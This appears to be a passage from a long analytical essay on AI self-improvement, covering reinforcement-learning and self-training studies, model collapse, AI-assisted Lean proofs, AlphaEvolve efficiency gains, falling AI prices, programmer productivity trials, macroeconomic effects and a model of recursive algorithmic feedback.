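In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the range of problems a model could solve. They began each round by giving the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote full solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model trained on those solutions. The model then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen to be hard but not impossible for it.

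After three rounds on each of five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The original models had left 538 test problems unsolved in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed on it. Of these, 226 became solvable, but about 38 others stopped being solvable, which left 350 unsolved.

The model may occasionally solve a problem counted here as "unsolved". After 256 failures in a row, we can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2 percent. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts would fail all 256 more than a quarter of the time. The model could therefore probably already solve some of the 226 problems on rare attempts, and training made those successes common.

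Some of the starting scores are also strange. A DeepSeek model designed for reasoning solved none of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, on its first attempt, and only 16.7 percent of them within 256 attempts. These scores are so low that the test settings may have handicapped the model.

The same data suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning can sometimes go beyond the base model. For one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on all three tests. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, slightly more than the curriculum achieved. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found therefore looks like a common result of particular models and training recipes. They left open whether much longer training would get past it.

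The teacher matters for the redistribution view because it supplied skills the model lacked. A few dozen of its worked solutions were enough for the model to start solving problems it had failed hundreds of times, so existing skills may be cheap to spread. But a company that already owned the strongest model would have to get worked solutions from human experts, or from a slow and expensive search by the model.

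### A few decisions make most of the difference

Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve, but not how training changed the way it solves them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied that change in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on a single attempt. To see how much of that gain they could reproduce without further training, the researchers then changed how the base model wrote its answers.

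The first experiment tested sharpening, the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model's most likely answers more likely. If that is true, raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power should have a similar effect. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, this recovered 18 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning for this model and 27 percent for a Llama model. On the AIME problems it was no better than greedy decoding. But the method only approximates true sharpening, and it worked poorly on long answers. The share that ended without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent, so part of the failure may come from the method rather than from sharpening itself.

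In the next experiment, both models ranked the possible next tokens at each point in an answer. The base model chose the token as usual unless the two models disagreed on the best one, which happened at about 4 percent of tokens. In those cases, the hybrid used the trained model's top choice. It got 18.4 percent right, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 109 percent.

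| What wrote the answers | Right on one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, sharpened only where training was likely to matter | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, taking its own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid, taking the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
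| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word recovered about a third of the gain. The trained model also used "Wait" frequently, often just before checking its work, but inserting the word by a fixed rule more than halved accuracy. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words with no obvious connection to checking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, an ability that inserting a stock phrase cannot provide.

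Only four percent of the tokens are borrowed, but each one changes everything the base model writes after it. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The hybrid also needs the trained model running alongside it to choose which tokens to borrow, so it can't replace the training.

The hybrid's results also show that pass@k can understate what training adds. Given 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. The trained model's choices therefore helped on problems it didn't solve by itself. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

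These results suggest that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen. The small model seems to have gained some judgement about how to use what it knew, but it hadn't gained new facts, and the base model could still write 96 percent of a good answer. A supporter of the redistribution view can accept this, because the gain still came from better use of existing knowledge.

### Training without outside answers

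Reinforcement learning of this kind needs problems with known answers. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, do without the answers and the problems, and start from a list of topics such as "Abstract Algebra". Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes a question on one of the topics, along with some reasoning and an answer.
2. It solves the question again without seeing that answer, then solves a reworded version. If either result differs from the original answer, the question goes.
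3. It attempts the question several more times. If every attempt gives the original answer, the question is too easy to teach anything, and it goes too.
4. Two copies of the model work on each remaining question. The student sees only the question and writes a response. The teacher also sees the reasoning and answer from step 1, and at each token of the student's response it computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
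5. The teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ, so that φ becomes (1 − β)φ + βθ, with a small β so that one bad batch does little damage. The improved teacher can then write the next set of questions.

In step 4, the student never has to copy the answer, which serves only as a hint that the teacher can partly ignore. Sick and colleagues tested this by switching off the filters and replacing 75 percent of the answers with wrong ones. The model still finished 3.3 points above its starting score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model trained to reproduce the same answers directly finished 4.4 points below its starting score.

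In the headline result, self-training raised the MMLU score of Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B from 37.5 to 47.7 percent when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 69.9 percent before self-training and gained only 1.2 points. Most of the 10.2-point gain therefore probably came from the model learning to give immediately some answers it could already reach by reasoning. Training on topics from two other tests, with no MMLU subjects, still raised the MMLU score by 5.1 points, which also suggests that much of the gain wasn't subject knowledge.

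Faster answers are still useful because they take less computing. Some gains also remained when the model could reason at length. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the small model went from 72.7 to 80.9 percent and a larger one from 84.4 to 93.0. The small model's average score over four tests was about the same as that of one Sick and colleagues trained in the same way on human-written questions and solutions, although training on the human material gave clearly better results on the word problems.

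Improvement in one subject sometimes came with a decline in another. For example, training on MMLU topics and everyday reasoning together lowered the MATH-500 score by 8.5 points. Sick and colleagues also list several limits: the method can only amplify what a model already knows, the filters measure consistency rather than truth, people chose the topics by hand, and the experiments used only small models. The topics also matched the subjects of the main tests, which gave the model useful outside guidance even though they contained no answers.

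In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier improved a model's mathematics by training it on questions it wrote and answers it chose by majority vote. Weaker models also learned more from this material than from data made with existing methods that expand a set of human examples. This is a practical way to redistribute ability from one model to others.

### How much self-marking gives up

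A model that grades its own work usually learns less than one that trains on correct answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* measures the difference with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Google's Gemma 3 models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and then tested on puzzles with up to eight.

The researchers compared two kinds of self-marking. In the simpler one, the model judged each of its solutions several times, and training made the ones it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. In the other, the model revised solutions it had rejected and trained on the pairs where its verdict changed from wrong to right.

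| Model size | Before training | Simple self-marking | Self-marking with revision | Training on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the smallest model gained nothing, the middle one got about 72 percent of the gain from training on true answers, and the largest got about 87 percent. The figures for simple self-marking are the best of four settings, so they slightly overstate how well it works. Bigger models lost less by marking their own work, which is encouraging for companies whose models are far larger than these, but three sizes and one kind of puzzle are not much to extrapolate from.

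Each round of the loop raised accuracy by less than the one before. With simple self-marking, the middle model went from 31.0 to 40.7 percent in the first round, then to 43.3 in the second and 44.1 in the third. When the researchers used true answers instead of self-marking in the second round, accuracy reached 53.2 percent.

The skills also transferred poorly to harder puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, three rounds of self-marking raised the middle model's score from 10 to 20 percent, while one round of self-marking and one using the true answers raised it to 30 percent. Outside the puzzles, training on 20,000 reasoning questions, many without a simple right answer, improved the model's score by only 1.6 points on MATH-500 and not at all on GSM8K. Doubling the number of questions added little. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from ones that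 only seemed plausible.

They also found that self-marking raised accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed pass@32. So the model had mostly become more reliable at puzzles it could already sometimes solve, much as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, though here the training never used the true answers.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Models can also train on their own writing much earlier, in pretraining. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation (Yang, 2026), addresses the problem that models learn very inefficiently from small collections of text. A model may need to see a fact stated in many different ways before it can use that fact, but a company manual states it once. Yang has a model rewrite a small collection into a large and varied one, then trains on the result.

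This bears on the objection that most useful knowledge at work is local. If a model can turn a few manuals and case files into thousands of pages of practice material, it could learn one company's procedures without anybody writing the extra text. But the new material would add nothing that those documents don't already imply, and it wouldn't capture what the staff know but never wrote down, which was a large part of the objection.

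Yang applies a similar idea to pretraining. A model starts with a fixed amount of human text, writes additional documents, and trains on both. None of the text comes from a finished chatbot, so this isn't distillation from a better model. Yang reports that it improves the model's basic abilities. The new documents contain no new facts, but they make the human text easier to learn from. If human text becomes scarce, this could help developers get more out of the existing supply, although the gains should shrink as the model exhausts what it can learn from that text.

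### When the loop makes a model worse

The best-known failure of self-training is model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a replacement for the whole training set. They trained the next model on that replacement and repeated the process. Unusual content disappeared first, because a finite sample often misses it, and later generations became repetitive. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

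Shumailov and colleagues discarded nearly all the earlier data at each generation in the experiment that alarmed people who expected the internet to fill up with AI-written text. A developer has no reason to do that. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original text in every round, quality fell only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each generation of models on the original data plus the output of all earlier generations. In experiments with text, images and molecules, this kept errors from building up across generations. Their simplest case, linear regression, shows why. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is the original error multiplied by 1 + 1/4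 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65.

Keeping real data therefore prevents collapse even as it becomes a small part of the mix, but it doesn't make a model better. To improve the model, someone or something has to select the good output, and poor selection can make the model worse. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles, the smallest model marked its own work so badly that it ended up worse than before in three of the four settings for simple self-marking.

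Mistakes that a model makes consistently are harder to catch. Suppose it has the wrong date for a treaty. It will write a question with that date as the answer, give the same date when it solves the question afresh, and give it again when the wording changes, so the mistake passes both filters in on-policy self-training. If the model is sometimes unsure of the date, the third step even keeps the question as useful practice. Such mistakes can add up over many rounds, which may partly explain why R-Zero, the system that writes its own questions and votes on the answers, got worse after its fourth round.

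The loss of rare solutions in reinforcement learning resembles a mild form of collapse. In both cases, a finite sample misses rare outputs, and training then makes them rarer. The remedies are also similar. Developers can limit collapse by keeping the original data, and they can limit the loss of rare solutions by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Developers who know about these failures can mostly avoid them, so the failures are better evidence about careless self-training than about self-training in general.

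### Proofs that nobody had written

Most of these experiments used small models and problems that were already solved. In 2026, much larger models began to prove new theorems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

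The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, it is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted it.

This is new knowledge, so AI can do more than redistribute what people know, at least in mathematics. Like every theorem, it follows from known axioms, but Riemann's successors did not already know it.

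A checker lets a model build on partial success, which partly explains how models can do this if training mostly makes them more reliable at what they could already do. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas, or intermediate results, and a model proves each one on a tenth of its attempts. It would get the whole proof right in one go once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. With a checker, it can work on one lemma until an attempt passes, keep that result and move on to the next, finishing after about 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each lemma to a half, it needs only about 200. So ordinary gains in reliability can let a model produce new results when it can save its progress.

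The arithmetic leaves out the work of finding the right lemmas, which people and Claude shared in this case. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Claude had contributed more independently in August. Anthropic staff asked it to work on the hypothesis and mostly just encouraged it, for example by telling it to "keep going", TechSpot reports. Claude didn't solve the problem then, but it improved a known partial result. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and Claude proved this for a larger share of them than anyone had before. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had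 needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. Anthropic described the result more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

People's earlier work also contributed to progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution in September, with the full result in Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Alpöge hours earlier, which built on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. At least in that project, the models had a promising human plan to work from.

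Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, already had a proof that mathematicians accepted. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, turned that proof into 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. This was redistribution in the sense that it made existing knowledge more reliable, but much of the work was probably similar to what the Riemann proof required. Spreading knowledge and creating it are therefore less distinct than the redistribution view suggests, at least when a computer can check each step.

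These proofs show what Claude and OpenAI's models can do with a combination of training on their own output, human text, enormous computing power, tools and, in some cases, expert guidance. Because none of the proofs is a controlled experiment on self-training, we can't tell from them how much of the ability came from it.

A checked proof can also leave people knowing that something is true without knowing why. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This hardly matters to a company that only wants a faster algorithm, but it matters more if the next discovery depends on a person, or another model, understanding the last one.

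Even in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows, experts still have to examine what the formal proof establishes, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. For the Riemann hypothesis, they can compare a short formal statement with one that mathematicians have used for more than a century. A hospital has no formal statement of what makes a good treatment plan, and it can't try ten versions of each step on a patient and keep the one that works.

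## Whether the gains reach the economy

The clearest economic gains from self-improvement so far are in the software and chips that AI runs on, because a software company can try ten versions of a program in an afternoon and keep the fastest, while a hospital can't test changes that quickly. In work further removed from AI development, the gains look smaller, and it is harder to tell how much AI contributed to them.

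### Savings in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, with a fast model supplying many ideas and a stronger one supplying better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, saves it in a database, and uses the most promising versions to prompt the models again.

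Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that frees an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide. Google had already used the rule for more than a year when the paper was published. The system also made a kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the training by 1 percent. It found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised circuit, and Google put the simpler version into a forthcoming AI chip.

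The faster kernel is a clear example of self-improvement, because Gemini models made Gemini cheaper to train. But one such gain can have little effect on total training time. Running 23 percent faster cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 percent. If that shortened training by only 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of training time, so eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only about 5 percent.

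Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is roughly $840 billion a year. If one scheduling rule let every owner spend 0.7 percent less, they would together save nearly $6 billion a year. That saving is worth having, but it is only about 0.02 percent of US GDP.

A year later, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also describes new savings. The system took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It cut the data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request by 20 percent, and its ideas for compilers reduced the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9 percent.

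Other companies have used AlphaEvolve too. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic, which moves goods for other firms, found routes that were 10.4 percent more efficient and saved over 15,000 kilometres a year, which implies that the original routes totalled only about 145,000 kilometres a year. AlphaEvolve has been available to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

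AI deserves much of the credit for these savings, although people chose the problems and wrote the tests, and Google's engineers might eventually have found some of the improvements themselves. Google chose which successes to publish, and its 2026 list gives no total to compare with the 0.7 percent, so we can't tell whether the savings are growing. The published results fit Nathan Lambert's expectations fairly well. The system does best where it has a single number to improve, and each success speeds up a small part of a much larger operation.

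### The price of a given answer

Customers benefit from more efficient AI mainly through lower prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, compares the lowest cost of reaching given scores at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games. A score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

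That is an extreme case, but prices also fell very fast on average, by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They fell by 66 percent a quarter when a score had just been reached, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge extra, until rivals catch up.

This is some of the best evidence that redistribution alone can bring large gains. A model could already score 75 percent in early 2025, so the same score in 2026 represents no new ability, but the price of reaching it fell by a factor of more than 700.

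Self-improvement doesn't explain all of this, because chips also got cheaper and sellers competed harder. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They started with models whose weights anyone can download and run. Sellers of these models compete with everyone else who runs them, so prices should stay close to the cost of computing. If prices fall faster when the sample includes closed models, the difference probably comes from shrinking profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues then removed the fall in hardware costs, about 30 percent a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

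The table applies this method to their estimates for the best-value models on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. Each number is the factor by which prices fell in a year, and the first column is the product of the last three, apart from rounding.

| Test | Total fall | Competition | Cheaper hardware | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
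| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

"Better algorithms" covers distillation, better training data, new model designs and everything else that isn't hardware or competition. The data don't show how much of this is self-improvement and how much is ordinary human research. Even a partial share would be valuable. If each had lowered prices by a factor of 1.8 a year, which is only a guess, self-improvement alone would have cut them by about 44 percent annually.

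The factor of 3 is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science test. When Gundlach and colleagues included all downloadable models instead of only the best-value ones, they found no fall in the price of achieving a given science score after allowing for cheaper hardware. They think this is because developers design many models for other goals, such as speed.

Prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which may be a sign of distillation. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it would lower prices most just after a new level of performance appears. Gundlach and colleagues mention it as a possible reason, but the temporary premium that Roodman and Bye describe would produce the same pattern. The data also end in November 2025, a few months before Claude began to lead a substantial share of Anthropic's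 research, so they can't be used to test whether automated research has made prices fall faster.

### What buyers pay

A 13-fold fall in price applies to a buyer who needs a fixed level of performance and switches whenever a cheaper model reaches it, which most buyers don't do. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how list prices changed across the whole range of models on sale, adjusted for capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, adjusted prices per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent. The entire fall came from better models arriving at similar prices. Adjusted prices didn't fall during the first seven months of 2026.

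Customers ultimately want completed tasks, and a newer model may use many more tokens to complete the same one. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task. But Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate and rely on token counts from a single point in time, so they are too limited to contradict that estimate.

Contaminated tests are a more serious worry. Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but the estimated price fell much more slowly under two of Zhu's three methods. A small model that has memorised an exam can match a large model's score very cheaply without being able to do the same work. Any price measure that relies on public test scores has this problem, including the 13-fold estimate.

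Customers who always want the best model have seen their costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length. When they held spending constant, progress on the science test was about half as fast.

How much these gains matter depends on a job's other costs. The less reliable of the two invoice agents cost about $31 per correct result, mostly for checking, compared with $20 for a person. If its running cost falls 13-fold, a correct result still costs $28, which is too much to replace the person. Making the agent more reliable would help far more. Lower running costs make the biggest difference where nobody checks each answer, or where a machine checks them and a company can afford thousands of attempts.

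### Programmers with and without AI

Programmers took up AI early, so their work is a natural place to look for productivity gains. The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who worked on large, established software projects. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

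That trial ran from February to June 2025, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so its results are dated. It also left little room for AI to help by passing on expert knowledge, because the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew things about them that no model had learned. Earlier studies that Becker and colleagues cite tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers, as we would expect if AI mainly passes on what experts already know.

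METR, which ran the trial, started a second one with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). This time, AI cut the time taken by 18 percent for ten of the original programmers and by 4 percent for 47 new recruits. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the uncertainty ranges run from a 38 percent saving to a 9 percent loss for the first group, and from a 15 percent saving to a 9 percent loss for the second.

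The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR that they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves nothing on eight of them and nine hours on each of the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 82. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will find no saving. METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the time AI saves. It had also cut programmers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them choosier, and it had trouble timing people who worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

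If we take the results for the ten returning programmers at face value, AI went from making their tasks take 19% longer to making them take 18% less time in about a year. Better models probably explain much of that change, but only the part that came from AI's help in building those models counts as self-improvement. More chips, human research and the programmers' growing experience with the tools also contributed.

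### Faster work and more valuable work

Finishing tasks sooner doesn't necessarily mean producing more value. METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of respondents' work with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without it. One of these questions asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

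The gap arises because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. With AI, the experiments take 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten making charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts together are worth a tenth as much as the experiments, the week's output is worth 1.1 times what it was before.

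Even the lower figures may be too high. Becker and colleagues found that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

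Still, a gain of 1.4 times would be very large for a tool that most of these people had used for less than two years. Respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These figures count against the strongest sceptical position, that AI helps with tests and demonstrations but hardly at all with real work. They are also far below the prediction by Favaro and Clark at Anthropic that today's models will increasingly let 100 people do the work of 1,000, although a company that reorganised itself around AI might gain more than the individuals in it do now.

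### Firms and the national accounts

Gains for technical workers can be large and still be hard to see in national statistics. If these workers earn 3 percent of national income and AI makes their work worth 1.4 times as much, national output would rise by about 1 percent. Spread over two or three years, that increase would be difficult to distinguish from normal variation in growth.

Economists at the Federal Reserve found little effect on the wider economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Effects on employment have been small and mixed, with some signs of change among early-career workers. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Carollo and colleagues did most of their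 analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

AI has also already raised GDP through the building of data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by about 1.3 percent of GDP. When Furman put that extra spending into the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, GDP rose by only about 0.3 percent. This is because roughly three-quarters of the spending goes to imports, mostly computers, which add nothing to American output. Adding the boom in technology shares, which makes households wealthier and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

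Neither figure is evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. In Furman's simulation, the construction would have raised GDP by as much if every finished data centre had stood idle. Share prices depend on what investors expect AI to earn later, and the gains could disappear if those expectations change. Furman leaves productivity out of the calculation and calls the signs of improvement so far "debatable and not large". So the boom has measurably affected the economy, but there is no sound way to credit a particular part of that 0.6 percent to self-improvement.

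### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP counts what people pay for something, which may be much less than it is worth to them. If someone would pay $60 a month for an AI adviser and gets it for $20, GDP includes the $20 and leaves out the other $40 of benefit. If the adviser also replaces a $200 visit to a lawyer, measured spending falls even though the customer is better off. GDP therefore tends to understate the gains from making existing knowledge cheaper.

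The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for one month, which gives a rough indication of how much some users value AI. But the answers were hypothetical and varied widely, with some people willing to give up more than they earned. METR also relied on Claude to estimate the salaries. Technical workers who use AI every day are a poor guide to the general public, and an employee's answer may not capture the value that goes to the employer.

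Official price indices can also lead to some of the growth being understated. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures consumer software prices by following the same product over time, without adjusting for the higher quality of new products. That method would have shown AI prices falling by only about 7 percent a year instead of 40. If prices fell 40 percent and customers spent $100 in each of two years, they would have bought about 67 percent more AI in the second year, but the statistics would show only 7 percent more. The effect on total GDP would be much smaller, partly because businesses buy a lot of AI to make other products, and GDP counts only the final products.

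Early figures for a new technology can also mislead. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. America was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology at the time, and economists later found that consumers benefited greatly from online shopping and good home internet access. AI may not follow the same path, but this history is a reason not to treat weak national figures in 2026 as final.

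For now, those figures best fit the sceptics' account of slow adoption. Most firms have barely begun to use AI, and Baumol's effect would hold down national growth even if programmers became much more productive. But most people who expect large gains from redistribution didn't expect them to appear in GDP this early. The falling price of a given answer and the reported gains among technical workers are what they would expect to see first. A better test will be whether productivity rises more in firms that have used AI intensively for several years than in similar firms that haven't.

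The national figures are much weaker evidence about whether self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. If only the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe improved quickly, progress inside AI labs could speed up considerably while GDP grew at its usual rate.

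## Whether the gains feed on themselves

Progress inside an AI company may speed up because of its AI models, or because the company is buying more chips and hiring more people. An improvement loop that depends on this extra spending slows when the spending does, whereas a self-sustaining loop could continue towards superintelligence without it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues built an economic model that helps distinguish the two.

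### From algorithms to capabilities and back

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. Training a system to match GPT-2 took about 1/700 as much compute in 2026 as in 2019, when GPT-2 was released, so efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year.

Past discoveries can speed up new ones by supplying better tools, or slow them down by using up the easy ideas. AI adds another effect, because better algorithms yield more capable models from the same training compute, and those models help find still better algorithms. The strength of this effect is the product of the elasticities at each step. If a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 percent, the strength is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

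If the direct effect of past discoveries is also 0.4, the total is 0.8. Progress speeds up without additional people or chips when the total is above 1. At 0.8, it slows unless the company adds people or chips, and the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by about 13 percent each time efficiency doubles. If AI became twice as useful for research, the total would be 1.2, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 15 percent.

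Nobody can measure all these effects separately, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities that are easier to estimate:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the chips they use for experiments. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The whole product can be called the loop strength. Like k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, it measures how much further improvement each improvement eventually produces.

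The feedback loop can weaken as AI improves. If people still have to choose which ideas to pursue, better models will eventually produce more ideas than they can judge. Chips for experiments may be a tighter limit. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. A shortage of good data, or of chips for training models or running the AI systems that do the research, would also weaken the loop.

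Economists have tried to estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for chips in AI development, but their results have been inconclusive. The cleanest test would be to randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which companies ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

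### Working the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research, meaning that 1 percent more research effort eventually yields 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency. They base this on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and an assumption that research effort has too.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' scores on many benchmarks onto one scale. Across past models, a 1 percent increase in computing power was associated with a rise of about 0.065 points, which gives the elasticity of 6.5 in their calculation. At that rate, a doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assume that algorithms that make training twice as efficient add as much as doubling computing power.

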